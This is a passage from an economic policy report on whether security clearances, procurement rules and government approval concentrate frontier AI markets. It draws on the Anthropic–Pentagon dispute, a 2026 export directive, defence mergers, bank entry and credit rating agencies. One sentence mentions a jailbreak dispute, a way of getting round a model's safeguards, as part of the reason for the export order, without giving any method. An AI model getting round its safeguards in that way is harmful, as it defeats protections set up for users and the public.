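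Six technology companies invested another $26 billion through a private sale of shares. They included Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google's parent company, Alphabet, all of which have agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity might have made these investments impossible if it had survived. Anthropic's exclusion did so little damage in large part because a court had confined it to government work.

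A less successful company might not have lasted long enough to benefit. A developer with $50 million in annual sales, including $30 million to the military, would lose 60 percent of its revenue under the designation still in force, and would have to pay for two lawsuits while its investors waited for the result.

### The export directive of June 2026

The government soon used its discretion against Anthropic again, this time with no purchase involved. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, attributes the order partly to a disagreement over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

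Three days after releasing both models, Anthropic shut them off for everyone instead of trying to separate foreign users from American ones. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30.

Eighteen days is short compared with the wait for a facility clearance, but the directive reached much further than the remaining Pentagon designation. It cut off private customers worldwide, including Americans with no ties to the government. No clearance or certificate could have protected Anthropic from it. There seems to be no public estimate of the company's lost revenue.

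The government may have had a good reason. Some analysts said the aim was to keep the Chinese government away from Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Others thought the process behind the reversal was too opaque for investors to rely on.

Official attitudes to Anthropic changed repeatedly between February and June. In February Hegseth threatened to declare the company essential to national security, and days later he declared it a risk. By April news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, while the Pentagon was removing Claude. In June the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and then relented. After a meeting at the G7 summit that month, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, yet the Pentagon's designation remained. Even a company that spends heavily on compliance cannot easily plan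 for such changes.

RUSI argues that the lack of shared standards makes the problem worse, because each developer has to bargain with the government alone. A company that officials have just labelled a risk is in a poor position to refuse their next request. In the same analysis, RUSI suggests that developers the government trusts could gain a commercial advantage by giving it early access to new models.

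But the directive could also lead to more competition. It showed foreign governments that they could lose access to an American model overnight, and it reportedly renewed their efforts to rely less on American technology. In Britain, a group including the defence contractor BAE Systems has announced plans for a national frontier model. The cost of compute makes it doubtful that any of these projects will reach the frontier.

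### Where the four views part

The Anthropic dispute shows that a government can exclude a company that has met its security requirements. It does not settle how much the requirements themselves matter, and the four views lead to different predictions about that.

The first disagreement is about what causes concentration. Dubach expects entry requirements to cause it, while the sceptics think the cost of compute would produce it anyway. Either side could cite a government market with few suppliers as evidence, so it matters whether the number of firms fell because the requirements became stricter or for some other reason.

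There is also disagreement about which firms compliance costs hurt. The sceptics' arithmetic suggests that they hurt small firms that build applications, while Trebbi and colleagues' results suggest that they hurt mid-sized ones. Supporters of strict security can accept some of these losses but would still want to know whether a cheaper rule would protect secrets equally well.

The effect of excluding a firm from a market depends on how broad the exclusion is and who replaces the firm. Anthropic lost its place on classified networks and rivals took over the work, but private investors gave Anthropic more money than ever. Critics of official discretion can reply that the result would have been very different if Hegseth's ban on commercial activity had stood, or if the company had been smaller. One case is not enough to establish which outcome is typical.

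The last disagreement is about whether government approval affects private sales. If banks and hospitals treat a clearance as proof that a model is safe, a small government market could shape a much larger private one, and Dubach would be right to worry. If they ignore the clearance, the sceptics are right that government rules can have little effect on the industry as a whole. Anthropic's experience is mixed. Consumers rushed to download Claude, but more than a hundred business customers asked whether they could safely keep using it.

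## Defence contracting: did clearances and procurement rules cause consolidation?

Defence contractors have worked under clearances and procurement rules for decades, so their industry is the nearest precedent for how those requirements might affect the AI industry. During the 1990s the number of US aerospace and defence prime contractors, the companies that contract directly with the government, fell from 51 to 5, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). The five were Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing.

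Other sources give different counts. Hyatt (2023), in *Effective Competition and Market Concentration in the Defense Industrial Base*, gives a fall from 50 to six between 1993 and 2000. Clark (2022), in *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security's—Not Competition's—Sake*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, gives a fall from 15 to five. All three counts must refer to companies big enough to lead major weapons programmes, because thousands of smaller firms still sold to the Pentagon. In fiscal 2000 the five largest contractors received only 31.3 percent of the Pentagon's contract spending.

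### Mergers and shrinking budgets

The main reason for the fall was a wave of mergers that the Pentagon encouraged. In 1993, with the Cold War over, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry invited defense executives to a dinner later known in the industry as "the last supper". He told them that budget cuts would endanger at least half of their companies and urged them to combine. *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) reports that the five largest contractors' share of spending had been roughly constant for nine years but started rising quickly in 1994. Over the decade it went from 21.7 percent to 31.3 percent.

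Four sets of mergers between 1994 and 1997 account for much of the consolidation. Northrop bought Grumman, Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta, Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon acquired the defence businesses of Hughes Aircraft and Texas Instruments.

The Defense Department's counts for ten kinds of weapon show how much of the decline happened in those years. The last row totals all ten, so it counts a company once for each kind of weapon it makes.

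| Weapon | Suppliers in 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All ten kinds | 62 | 31 | 25 |

Of the 37 suppliers lost over thirty years, 31 were gone by 1998. Clearances are a poor explanation for such a sudden drop. The companies that merged were established contractors that must already have had clearances, and a company rarely leaves a market because of a requirement it has already met. Merging would have let two firms share one security department, but that saving was probably small compared with the cost of keeping two half-empty aircraft factories open.

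Procurement rules do not explain the consolidation any better, because Congress was loosening them at the time. Laws passed in 1994 and 1996 gave officials more discretion and made it easier to buy commercial products. These laws did little for weapons makers, however, because the main change was a simpler procedure for contracts below $100,000, which made up only 0.7 percent of contract spending.

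In the free-entry model from the earlier sections, the number of firms plus one is proportional to the square root of the ratio of demand to fixed cost. A fall from 51 firms to 5 would therefore require fixed costs to rise about 75-fold relative to demand. Pentagon contract spending fell by only 12 percent after inflation between fiscal 1990 and 2000, although that total includes fuel and food as well as weapons, and companies were also reacting to cuts they expected. Nobody seems to claim that clearances became dozens of times more expensive in those years.

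Entry requirements may have mattered more afterwards. Defence budgets grew quickly after September 11, 2001, and mergers slowed to $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth, compared with $10 billion to $11 billion a year in periods of falling budgets. The total in the table still fell from 31 to 25. This suggests that shrinking budgets were not the whole explanation, since the extra money should then have attracted new suppliers.

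Clark attributes the lack of new suppliers to barriers to entry. A submarine builder needs a shipyard that costs billions of dollars, and must also pay very high compliance costs and learn to navigate the contracting bureaucracy. Clearances may be among these barriers, but the supplier counts cannot separate their effect from that of the shipyard. The Department of Defense adds that new weapons programmes are so rare that a losing bidder may be unable to keep its designers employed until the next one.

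### What the mergers did to competition and cost

The effects of the consolidation, whatever its cause, are a guide to what the government might face if the number of AI suppliers fell. Carril and Duggan measured these effects using records of 4.3 million contract actions (new contracts and later changes to them) from fiscal 1985 to 2001. They sorted the records into 97 markets, such as guided missiles, ships and medical services.

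To measure how having fewer sellers affects bidding, Carril and Duggan used the fact that the same merger affected some markets much more than others. Simply comparing markets that had many sellers with markets that had few would be misleading, because a company with a far better product may both dominate its market and win contracts without competition. In that case, the better product would explain both the lack of rivals and the lack of bidding.

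When two firms with market shares of a and b percent merge, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab.

Before their merger, Lockheed had 21.62 percent of the guided-missile market and Martin Marietta had 4.86 percent, so the merger should have raised the index for that market by about 210 points. In the market for guns and similar weapons, Martin Marietta had 20.68 percent but Lockheed had only 0.02 percent, so the expected rise was less than one point. The following year, the index actually rose by about 400 points for missiles and 60 for guns. Carril and Duggan used the expected increases from all four sets of mergers to predict concentration in each market, then checked whether the Pentagon's contracts changed more in markets with higher predicted concentration.

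They found that competition fell. If two firms that each held 10 percent of a market merged, the index would rise by 200 points. The share of Pentagon spending awarded without competition, or after only one bid, would then rise by about 7 percentage points from an average of 42 percent. The share spent through cost-plus contracts, which cover the contractor's costs and add a profit, would rise by about 5 points from an average of 15 percent. Officials prefer fixed prices because they give the contractor a reason to control its costs.

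Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman also planned to merge in 1997, but the Justice Department blocked the deal. Competition did not decline in the markets that this merger would have affected most, which suggests that the completed mergers caused the decline elsewhere. Across the Pentagon as a whole, however, the share of contract actions awarded competitively rose from 70.5 percent in fiscal 1990 to 77.4 percent in 2000. The mergers left some markets with less competition than there would have been without them.

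Less competition did not clearly make weapons more expensive. Carril and Duggan examined 194 large acquisition programmes, 118 of them run by companies that merged. After a merger, a programme's estimated cost rose by only 1 to 2 percent compared with the others, which could easily be chance. But the estimate is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about a tenth to a rise of about an eighth, which would be a large sum for a fighter programme.

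The estimate also comes mostly from programmes that were already running when the contractor merged, so it provides little evidence of what merged firms charged for new ones. The study could not measure quality either, and a contractor with fewer rivals might keep its price the same but do less testing.

Competition had mixed results in individual cases. When the Army reopened a truck contract to competition in 2009, the winning bid was reportedly 33 percent below the previous price, Clark notes. But the Army cancelled a competition for a new combat vehicle because only one company had entered by the October 2019 deadline, and Clark estimates that this delayed the programme by at least two to three years. A similar delay would be worse in AI, where the best model may be out of date within months.

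### Whether the government could hold down AI prices

Carril and Duggan think the merged contractors did not raise prices much because the government is a powerful buyer. It is often the only customer, and it will award more contracts in the future. About 70 percent of Lockheed Martin's revenue comes from sales to the US government, so the company has good reason not to anger it by overcharging. The mergers may also have lowered production costs, which would have offset higher profit margins. Carril and Duggan favour the buyer-power explanation but could not test it against this alternative.

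The government does not have that kind of power over frontier developers. This is partly because its purchases are small compared with their private sales, but a company that sells little to the government also gains little by overcharging it. How easily the company can sell to other customers matters more.

If a missile factory lost a $100 million government order and saved $60 million in costs, it would be $40 million worse off. An AI developer that lost a $100 million government order for computing time might be able to sell that time to private customers for $95 million. It would then lose only $5 million, so a threat to cancel would give the government much less bargaining power. Anthropic's refusal of the "any lawful use" clause fits this pattern, although its reasons were not mainly about money.

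The government has a different protection when it buys the same AI service as everyone else, because private customers keep the price down and officials can look up what they pay. That protection is weaker for a special version on a classified network, which has no private buyers. An application firm that sells mostly to the military is closer to Lockheed Martin's position, and the government could have considerable buyer power over it.

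Even in defence, buyer power has limits. TransDigm, which makes aircraft parts, charged the Pentagon many times the cost of the materials for some components. Clark blames this partly on the Pentagon's habit of ordering just a few parts at a time. Congress regularly scrutinises large weapons programmes but may not scrutinise small orders, and a department's subscription to an AI tool could escape scrutiny in the same way.

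Defence mergers can also leave a contractor dependent on a rival for a key component. In 2018 Northrop Grumman bought Orbital ATK, a major maker of rocket motors that Boeing had been relying on for its bid to build a new nuclear missile. Boeing later withdrew, leaving Northrop Grumman as the only bidder, and Clark cites this dependence as one reported reason. A frontier AI developer could face a similar problem without any merger if it needs a rival's classified cloud to reach the military.

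### Evidence about the requirements themselves

The number of companies selling to the Pentagon has kept falling since the big mergers. Between fiscal 2015 and 2022, the Pentagon lost about 19,000 prime contractors, more than a quarter of the total, even though its contract spending grew faster than inflation. There were far too few mergers in those years to explain the loss. According to the Department of Defense, the number of small businesses in the defence industry fell by more than 40 percent in about a decade. The department's spending with small businesses still reached a record $80.3 billion in 2021, so the money was evidently going to fewer of them.

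This is better evidence for the critics than the 51-to-5 figure, because many of these companies left or stayed away without a merger. But it does not show why they did so. Makers of cast and forged metal parts told the department that its accounting and cybersecurity rules added unreimbursed costs. They also complained of thin profits, small and irregular orders, and outdated paper drawings that they had to convert before production. A company with a better-paying private customer might leave for any of these reasons.

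If clearances were a major cause of concentration, the Pentagon's suppliers should be more concentrated than those of civilian agencies, because the military does more classified work. Hyatt compared the two using federal contract records from fiscal 2001 to 2022 and found tentative evidence that worries about concentration in defence are largely overstated. To make the comparison fairer, he also repeated the analysis without products for which a single agency made more than 90 percent of purchases, such as warships. This excludes some of the products most likely to involve secrets, and the records omit confidential contracts entirely. His result is therefore weaker evidence about classified work such as intelligence analysis than about ordinary purchases such as office software.

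Carril and Duggan have the same difficulty. They left out classified contracts, which made up only 1.4 percent of spending in an average year. Some of the remaining contracts presumably also required cleared staff, but the data do not show which ones.

GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* (2018) found that the Pentagon's industrial security agency had streamlined the process for clearing companies since 2005 but still faced challenges. That finding does not show how many companies the process kept out. Federal News Network's *WeWork model for SCIFs could increase small business participation* reports that Moshe Schwartz of the National Defense Industrial Association, which represents defence companies, argued for shared secure facilities before a House subcommittee. The Federation of American Scientists has made much the same case.

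None of this work isolates the effect of clearances. To do so, a study would need to compare similar companies that waited different lengths of time for clearances, such as those that applied just before and just after a backlog developed. It could then measure how many in each group were still trying to sell to the military two years later.

The most relevant research on AI companies suggests that clearances may not be the most important requirement. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed decision-makers at AI firms of different sizes, ages and locations, then interviewed some of them about their reasons. They regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its buying practices. Bowne considers contract law and procurement practice among the biggest obstacles. AI firms want to negotiate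 terms, start work soon and change the product as they learn, while traditional defence contracts fix the requirements in advance.

Bowne's survey, like others, records what companies complain about but doesn't establish which rules kept them out. It also predates most of the growth in frontier developers' revenue. A company that now has billions of dollars in private sales may find the Pentagon a less attractive customer than it did then, or may be better able to handle the paperwork.

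### Other transaction agreements

Bowne's main remedy is wider use of other transaction agreements, which avoid the standard acquisition rules. The Pentagon has been able to use them for research since 1989 and for prototypes since 1994. Until 2016, a company that built a successful prototype this way had to switch to a traditional contract to produce it in quantity. Congress then allowed production to continue under the same kind of agreement, which removed one reason for commercial firms to stay away.

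The evidence that these agreements bring in more suppliers is encouraging but limited. Their use more than doubled between fiscal 2019 and 2020, and most of the money the Department of Defense committed through them went to nontraditional contractors that had competed for it. The number of companies selling research and development to the department rose by about 9 percent over ten years, while most other sectors lost suppliers. The department attributes some of this difference to the new contracting methods.

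But most of the growth in 2020 came from research on COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, so it was due to the pandemic as well as to the better contract. Many of the companies were presumably drug makers that did not intend to become regular military suppliers. An other transaction agreement also does not exempt a company from the clearance rules. The start-up in Virginia could avoid months of contract paperwork and still have to wait for its facility clearance.

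Easier contracts can also lead to vendor lock-in. Commercial products have made up at least 88 percent of the department's new awards since 2011, compared with 30 to 50 percent in the early 2000s. Companies usually sell these products without the technical details that a rival would need to maintain or improve them. The department advises its buyers to negotiate for rights to those details during the first competition, while several companies still want the contract. An agency buying AI could likewise insist during the first competition on owning the data and test results it would need to switch to another model.

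### SpaceX and military launches

SpaceX shows that a newcomer can pass a demanding review and take business from established contractors. The Air Force requires a rocket to be certified before it can carry the most important military satellites. United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, was for years the only company that could launch most of them. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 for the chance to compete, and the Air Force certified its Falcon 9 rocket in May 2015.

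Less than a year later, SpaceX won an $82.7 million contract to launch a GPS satellite. United Launch Alliance, the established company, had not bid, so the award does not show how direct competition would have affected the price. In 2020 the military divided its next several years of large launches roughly 60 to 40 between United Launch Alliance and SpaceX. With those shares, the market for these launches would still be highly concentrated, but its Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be 5,200, about half the 10,000 of a market with a single supplier.

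The Defense Department's 2022 figures do not reflect this change. They list Boeing and Lockheed Martin as the only suppliers of expendable launch vehicles in 2020 and omit SpaceX, apparently because it lands and reuses part of its rocket. Counts of traditional suppliers can therefore omit a new company that enters with a different product.

SpaceX had advantages that most start-ups lack. It was already carrying cargo for NASA and satellites for private customers, so it could keep flying, earning money and building a record while the Air Force reviewed its rocket. A frontier developer with private customers is in a similar position, unlike a small firm whose product is useful only to the military.

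### The Air Force's open competitions

A change in how the Air Force awards small research contracts offers stronger evidence, because it lets researchers compare similar companies. Through the Small Business Innovation Research programme, the Air Force pays small firms to develop new technology. It traditionally chose specific topics, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. Around 2018 it also began running open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

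Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared companies that narrowly won an award with companies that narrowly lost. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the combined ranking decided who won. These two groups should be much alike, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme.

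Winning an open competition raised a firm's chance of getting a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, or 69 percent of the sample average. It also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a traditional competition had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but it made a firm more likely to win another award from the same programme. This suggests that some companies relied on small research contracts without selling the military a product.

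Open competitions attracted younger firms with less defence experience, but Howell and colleagues found that this difference did not fully explain the better results. Open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to the traditional competitions, and the benefit was not confined to the youngest or smallest firms. One of the researchers worked for the Air Force, but the comparison relies on rankings made before anyone knew how the companies would do.

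The best-known winner is Anduril, a weapons and software company founded in 2017. Its first contract with the US government was an open award in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts. In 2024 the Air Force chose it over Boeing and Lockheed Martin as one of two companies to go on to build a new drone.

The findings of Howell and colleagues are good evidence that procurement rules affect who enters the market, and that the government can change those rules cheaply. None of the programme's projects are classified, so the findings are not evidence about clearances. An open award may help a company get a clearance later by introducing it to a military office that could sponsor it, but Howell and colleagues did not test this. A small research award would not pay for training a frontier model. The companies most likely to benefit are those that build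 applications, and compliance costs also seem to hurt them most.

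## Finance: do compliance costs and official recognition keep new firms out?

Finance has two useful tests of how much official approval itself discourages newcomers, which the Air Force's open competitions could not show. American banks faced many new rules after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and economists have studied whether those rules stopped people from founding banks. In credit ratings, the government gave legal weight to a few firms' opinions and decades later made it easier for others to qualify.

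### The collapse in new banks

From 1976 to 2009, investors founded an average of more than 130 banks a year in the United States. From 2010 to 2015 they founded four in total, according to the Federal Reserve working paper *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014). The only new bank of 2013 was the Bank of Bird-in-Hand, which serves the Amish in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania.

The number of commercial banks fell by 14 percent between 2007 and 2013. Many banks failed in those years, but banks left the industry, through failure or merger, at about the same overall rate as before the crisis. *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry* (McCord and Prescott, 2014) attributes about two-thirds of the decline to the lack of new banks. McCord and Prescott's simulation, described in *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession* (McCord, Prescott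 and Sablik, 2015), suggests that the country would have lost 269 banks instead of 836 if entry had continued at a typical rate.

Tighter regulation and low interest rates could both have kept new banks out after the financial crisis. In 2009 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) began subjecting new banks to extra capital requirements and frequent examinations for seven years instead of three. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main package of post-crisis rules, in 2010. Interest rates were also close to zero, which is particularly bad for a new bank because it lacks the older, higher-rate loans that still earn interest for established banks. New banks also keep about 22 percent of their assets in overnight lending to other banks, compared with about 4 percent at small established banks.

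To separate these causes, Adams and Gramlich used records of where and when new banks opened from 1976 to 2013. They estimated how the chance of a new bank opening in each county varied with interest rates, population, income and other local conditions. They also included a variable that switches on in 2010, to capture whatever else changed after the crisis. The table shows how many new banks a year their model predicts. The bottom-right figure comes from multiplying the two effects.

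| Economic conditions | Without the post-crisis change | With the post-crisis change |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2006 | 136 | 9 |
| As in 2013 | 34 | About 2 |

Low interest rates and weak demand alone would have reduced the number from 136 to 34, or by 75 percent. The post-crisis change alone would have reduced it by 94 percent. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because many would-be founders had more than one reason to stay out. The 75 percent figure, the study's best-known result, therefore does not mean that regulation caused at most the other 25 percent.

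Adams and Gramlich cannot separate the effect of post-crisis regulation from investors' new fear of risk and any special effect of near-zero interest rates, because one variable captures all three. They conclude that regulation alone could have caused between 0 and 93 percent of the decline. They have some evidence of other causes, since established banks also expanded into far fewer new areas even though the FDIC's stricter treatment of new banks did not apply to them.

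Likewise, if the start-up in Virginia can afford neither computing power nor a secure room, making only one of them cheaper will not bring it into the market. A reform of the clearance rules could therefore appear to fail even if those rules were a serious obstacle.

### After interest rates rose

McCord and colleagues doubted that weak profits were the main explanation. Banks' net interest income after the crisis was similar to its level in the recovery from the 2001 recession and higher than in the recovery from the 1981–82 recession, yet many more people founded banks in those earlier recoveries. They also pointed out that Adams and Gramlich's model, read literally, predicts almost no new banks even if the economy returned to its 2006 condition.

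Later events support them. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate above 5 percent in 2023, and small banks' operating income rose markedly, but investors founded only nine banks that year. In *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study, Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026) think technology is now the biggest reason so few new banks open. A bank once needed a local building and staff to reach a town's customers. A large bank can now serve them through a phone app, so the town has less need for a new bank.

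Their model covers 1960 to 2023 and attributes a smaller role to regulation. In the model, a large cut in both the volume of federal rules and the capital a new bank needs would add only 13 or "five to six" new banks a year (the article gives both figures). An average of 185 new banks opened each year from 1960 to 2006.

These estimates are rough. Jones and colleagues measure regulation by counting pages in the Federal Register, which publishes rules for the whole economy, and technology by total private investment in computers and software. That investment has grown for sixty years, so the estimated effect of technology may include the effects of anything else that changed gradually over the same period. When they added the share of customers who bank online or by phone, that share had a statistically significant effect, which fits their explanation, but general technology investment no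 longer did.

Frontier AI presents a similar difficulty. Computing costs and security requirements have both risen in recent years, so researchers who only compared the number of developers before and after a new rule could easily attribute a decline to the wrong cause.

### Costs inferred from banks that stay small

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, measured the cost of bank regulation from banks' behavior. Some of Dodd-Frank's rules apply only to banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and others only above $50 billion. After 2010, an unusual number of banks stayed just below these limits. Before the law, there were 1.09 banks with $10 billion to $11 billion in assets for every one with $9 billion to $10 billion. Afterwards there were 0.42. Nothing similar happened at round numbers with no legal significance, such as $20 billion.

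A bank that stays small to avoid a rule gives up profit, and the amount it is willing to give up shows how costly it expects the rule to be. A bank that would otherwise have $10.2 billion in assets loses almost nothing by shrinking to $10 billion. One that would have $15 billion loses much more, so it is more likely to accept the rules. A bank somewhere between these sizes would find the two choices equally profitable, and its cost of complying equals the profit it would lose by shrinking.

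In the model, banks with larger balance sheets pay more for each extra dollar of funding. If k is a bank's natural size divided by the threshold, shrinking to the threshold costs it this share of its profit:

1 − (1 + ln k)/k.

Alvero and colleagues estimated k by comparing banks' actual sizes with the smooth pattern expected without the rules. At the lower threshold, the bank that was indifferent between shrinking to avoid the rules and staying above the threshold had a natural size of about $11 billion, so k was about 1.1. The formula then gives a cost of about 0.4 percent of profit. Shrinking by a tenth costs so little because the bank gives up its least profitable business first.

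The estimated compliance cost was 0.41 percent of annual profits at the $10 billion asset threshold, plus another 0.11 percent at $50 billion. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, this comes to $4.16 million a year, enough to pay 52 compliance officers. When Congress relaxed some of the rules in 2018, the estimated cost fell by about half at the lower threshold and almost disappeared at the higher one, as expected if the method works.

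Surveys of banks gave much higher estimates of the cost of Dodd-Frank, 1.8 percent of profits in one and 9.9 percent in another. Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks exaggerated to get the rules relaxed. The gap may also exist partly because their method leaves out rules that apply to banks of every size, which a bank answering a survey might include. Even so, the comparison is a reason to be cautious about the surveys in which technology companies call security requirements their greatest obstacle.

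The method provides little evidence about entry because a typical new bank has about $33 million in assets, far below $10 billion. To study entry, Alvero and colleagues used a simulation in which founders consider the rules they might face if their banks grow. It predicted only 0.18 percent fewer banks in the long run. It also predicted that the largest banks would gain market share despite facing the strictest rules, because medium-sized banks would shrink to avoid the rules and fewer small banks would enter.

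The same approach could work for AI if Congress passes S. 5601, the Senate bill with a $100 million contract threshold. If many companies kept their Pentagon contracts just below that amount, an economist could estimate what the reporting duties cost them. The FedRAMP and clearance rules have no such threshold, so their cost will be harder to infer from what companies do.

### Applications since 2025

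The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks, has recently been encouraging new ones. Its fact sheet, OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026), lists applications for each year since 1990:

| Period | Applications | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 (the peak) | 138 | 116 |
| 2006 | 57 | 47 |
| 2009 | 22 | 13 |
| 2011 to 2024, total | 48 | 25 |
| 2025 | 18 | 7 |
| 2026, to August 5 | 22 | 14 |

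These figures cover only part of the market because state governments also charter banks. National applications had fallen by more than half from their peak before the financial crisis began, and by 84 percent before Congress passed Dodd-Frank. Sanneh (2026), in *De novo applications are up, but the tide isn't turning back*, also reports that the decline in new banks began well before 2008.

The recent increase is large compared with the previous decade. If applications continued at the rate of the first seven months, 2026 would bring about 37, more than any year since 2008. In August the FDIC also promised suitable applicants a provisional answer on deposit insurance within 120 days, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Receives 40 New Bank Applications in 18 Months* (2026). Faster approval may have encouraged some founders, but over half of the 40 applications since the start of 2025 involve digital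 assets, according to Markets Media's *Majority of Bank Charter Applications Involve Digital Assets* (2026). Regulators became friendlier at the same time as a new line of business emerged, so the increase is weak evidence that the old process kept ordinary local banks from opening.

Approval can also become a bottleneck when more firms apply. PYMNTS's *OCC Charter Backlog Could Leave Late FinTech Applicants Behind* (2026) reported that by November the OCC had a backlog of applications and too few staff. Companies that applied early could have their charters while later applicants were still waiting, even though the same rules applied to everyone.

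For some applicants, a charter is a cost of doing business but also a selling point with customers. In September the OCC conditionally approved a national charter for Bastion, which issues stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value) under other companies' brands. Its chief executive, Nassim Eddequiouaq, said that banks could not rely on financial technology firms without federal regulation, and that Bastion could now be "that regulated partner", according to PYMNTS's *OCC Opens Three Bank Doors to Stablecoins and AI Agents* (2026).

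### How credit ratings gained legal weight

Credit rating agencies have benefited from official approval for much longer. A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay, and Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch were selling ratings long before any government began approving rating agencies. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, let brokers hold less capital against possible losses on a bond if it had good ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". Other regulators later used the same category in rules for money-market funds and other investors.

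This made a recognized agency's ratings valuable regardless of their accuracy. Suppose a broker owns $100 million of bonds and must hold capital worth 6 percent of their value if a recognized agency has rated them well, but 15 percent otherwise. A good rating from that agency lowers the required capital from $15 million to $6 million. If capital costs the broker 10 percent a year, the $9 million difference saves it $900,000 a year, even if it ignores the agency's opinion. An unrecognized agency could not offer that saving, even if it had better analysts.

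The SEC did not define "nationally recognized" in 1975. Its staff accepted the three established agencies at once, but any other agency needed a no-action letter saying the staff would not recommend enforcement action against brokers who relied on its ratings. The most important test was whether the main users of ratings in the United States already accepted the agency. A new agency would have had trouble passing this test, because investors had less reason to use ratings that did not count under the rules. The sponsorship rule for facility clearances puts AI companies in a similar position.

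Egan-Jones, a small agency that charged investors instead of the companies it rated, applied for recognition in 1998 and did not receive it until 2007. The SEC's staff recognized four other agencies in the 1980s and early 1990s, but all four became part of Fitch through mergers. By the end of 2000, only the original three were left. The staff then recognized DBRS, a Canadian agency, in 2003 and A.M. Best, an insurance specialist, in 2005.

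### What happened when recognition became easier

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced no-action letters with a registration process. The SEC generally had to approve an application or begin proceedings to reject it within 90 days. An applicant needed three years' experience and statements from at least ten large institutional investors that had used its ratings. Agencies that already had no-action letters did not need those statements, so the requirement was a barrier to entry even by Stigler's narrow definition.

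The number of recognized credit rating agencies rose from five to ten within two years, but market shares changed much less. According to the SEC's annual reports, the three largest agencies had about 98 percent of outstanding ratings around the time of the reform and still had about 95 percent in the early 2020s. S&P's share grew from roughly two-fifths to about half, with most of the gain coming from Fitch. Moody's has about a third and Fitch about an eighth, which puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 3,500, roughly twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

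These totals understate how well some newcomers have done, because most outstanding ratings are for government bonds, where the big agencies are especially strong. Smaller agencies have done much better in asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by pools of loans. One of them, Kroll, entered in 2010 by buying a small agency that the SEC had already registered. A technology company can save time in the same way by buying a firm that already has a facility clearance, though the new ownership has to satisfy the government.

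The big rating agencies also kept their position after their ratings lost much of their legal force. Dodd-Frank required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules, but private investors had already written ratings into their own. Many investment funds can buy only bonds with a certain grade, and the companies that compile bond indexes often name the agencies whose ratings they count. A company selling bonds therefore has good reason to pay one of those agencies even if no federal rule requires it.

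It is hard to say how much of this demand came from government recognition. Moody's, S&P and Fitch would have had an advantage even without the SEC, because they were already the leading agencies in 1975 and investors like to compare many bonds on a familiar scale. But the reform shows that allowing more firms to qualify may not be enough to win them customers. The new banks differ from the rating agencies because the evidence that compliance costs kept them out is uncertain, and no rule requires anyone to put money in a particular bank.

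FedRAMP's new process could have a similarly modest effect on AI markets. More companies should be able to get certified without a sponsor, but agencies and their contractors may keep using their current suppliers. The number of certified companies would then be a poor measure of competition. It would be better to look at who wins new contracts.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A buyer can test an AI model much faster than an investor can test a credit rating. If one model completed 70 percent of a set of 1,000 agency tasks and another completed 75 percent, the gap would be about two and a half times its standard error, the usual measure of chance variation. The agency could probably run the test in a day.

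Now suppose an established rating agency and a newcomer each give 1,000 companies a high grade. About two of the established agency's companies default each year, but only one of the newcomer's does. The newcomer is better, but investors would need about 19 years of results to be equally confident that the difference was not luck. In practice it might take longer, because defaults tend to cluster in recessions. Until then, investors have to rely on reputation, which favours old firms.

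A new AI developer can therefore prove the quality of its model without decades of history, so an incumbent's advantage should be less durable than Moody's has been. Models also change so often that a good record with last year's version may count for little, which has no close equivalent in credit ratings.

Security is closer to credit risk. An agency can hire experts to attack a supplier's systems, but a supplier that passes the test may still lose its secrets to a better-equipped foreign intelligence service or a trusted employee. Years without a known theft are only weak evidence of good security, because a competent spy would try to leave no trace. Officials will probably keep relying on certificates and past experience to judge security, even when they can see for themselves that a newcomer has the better model.

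## Pharmaceuticals: does approval before sale favour large firms?

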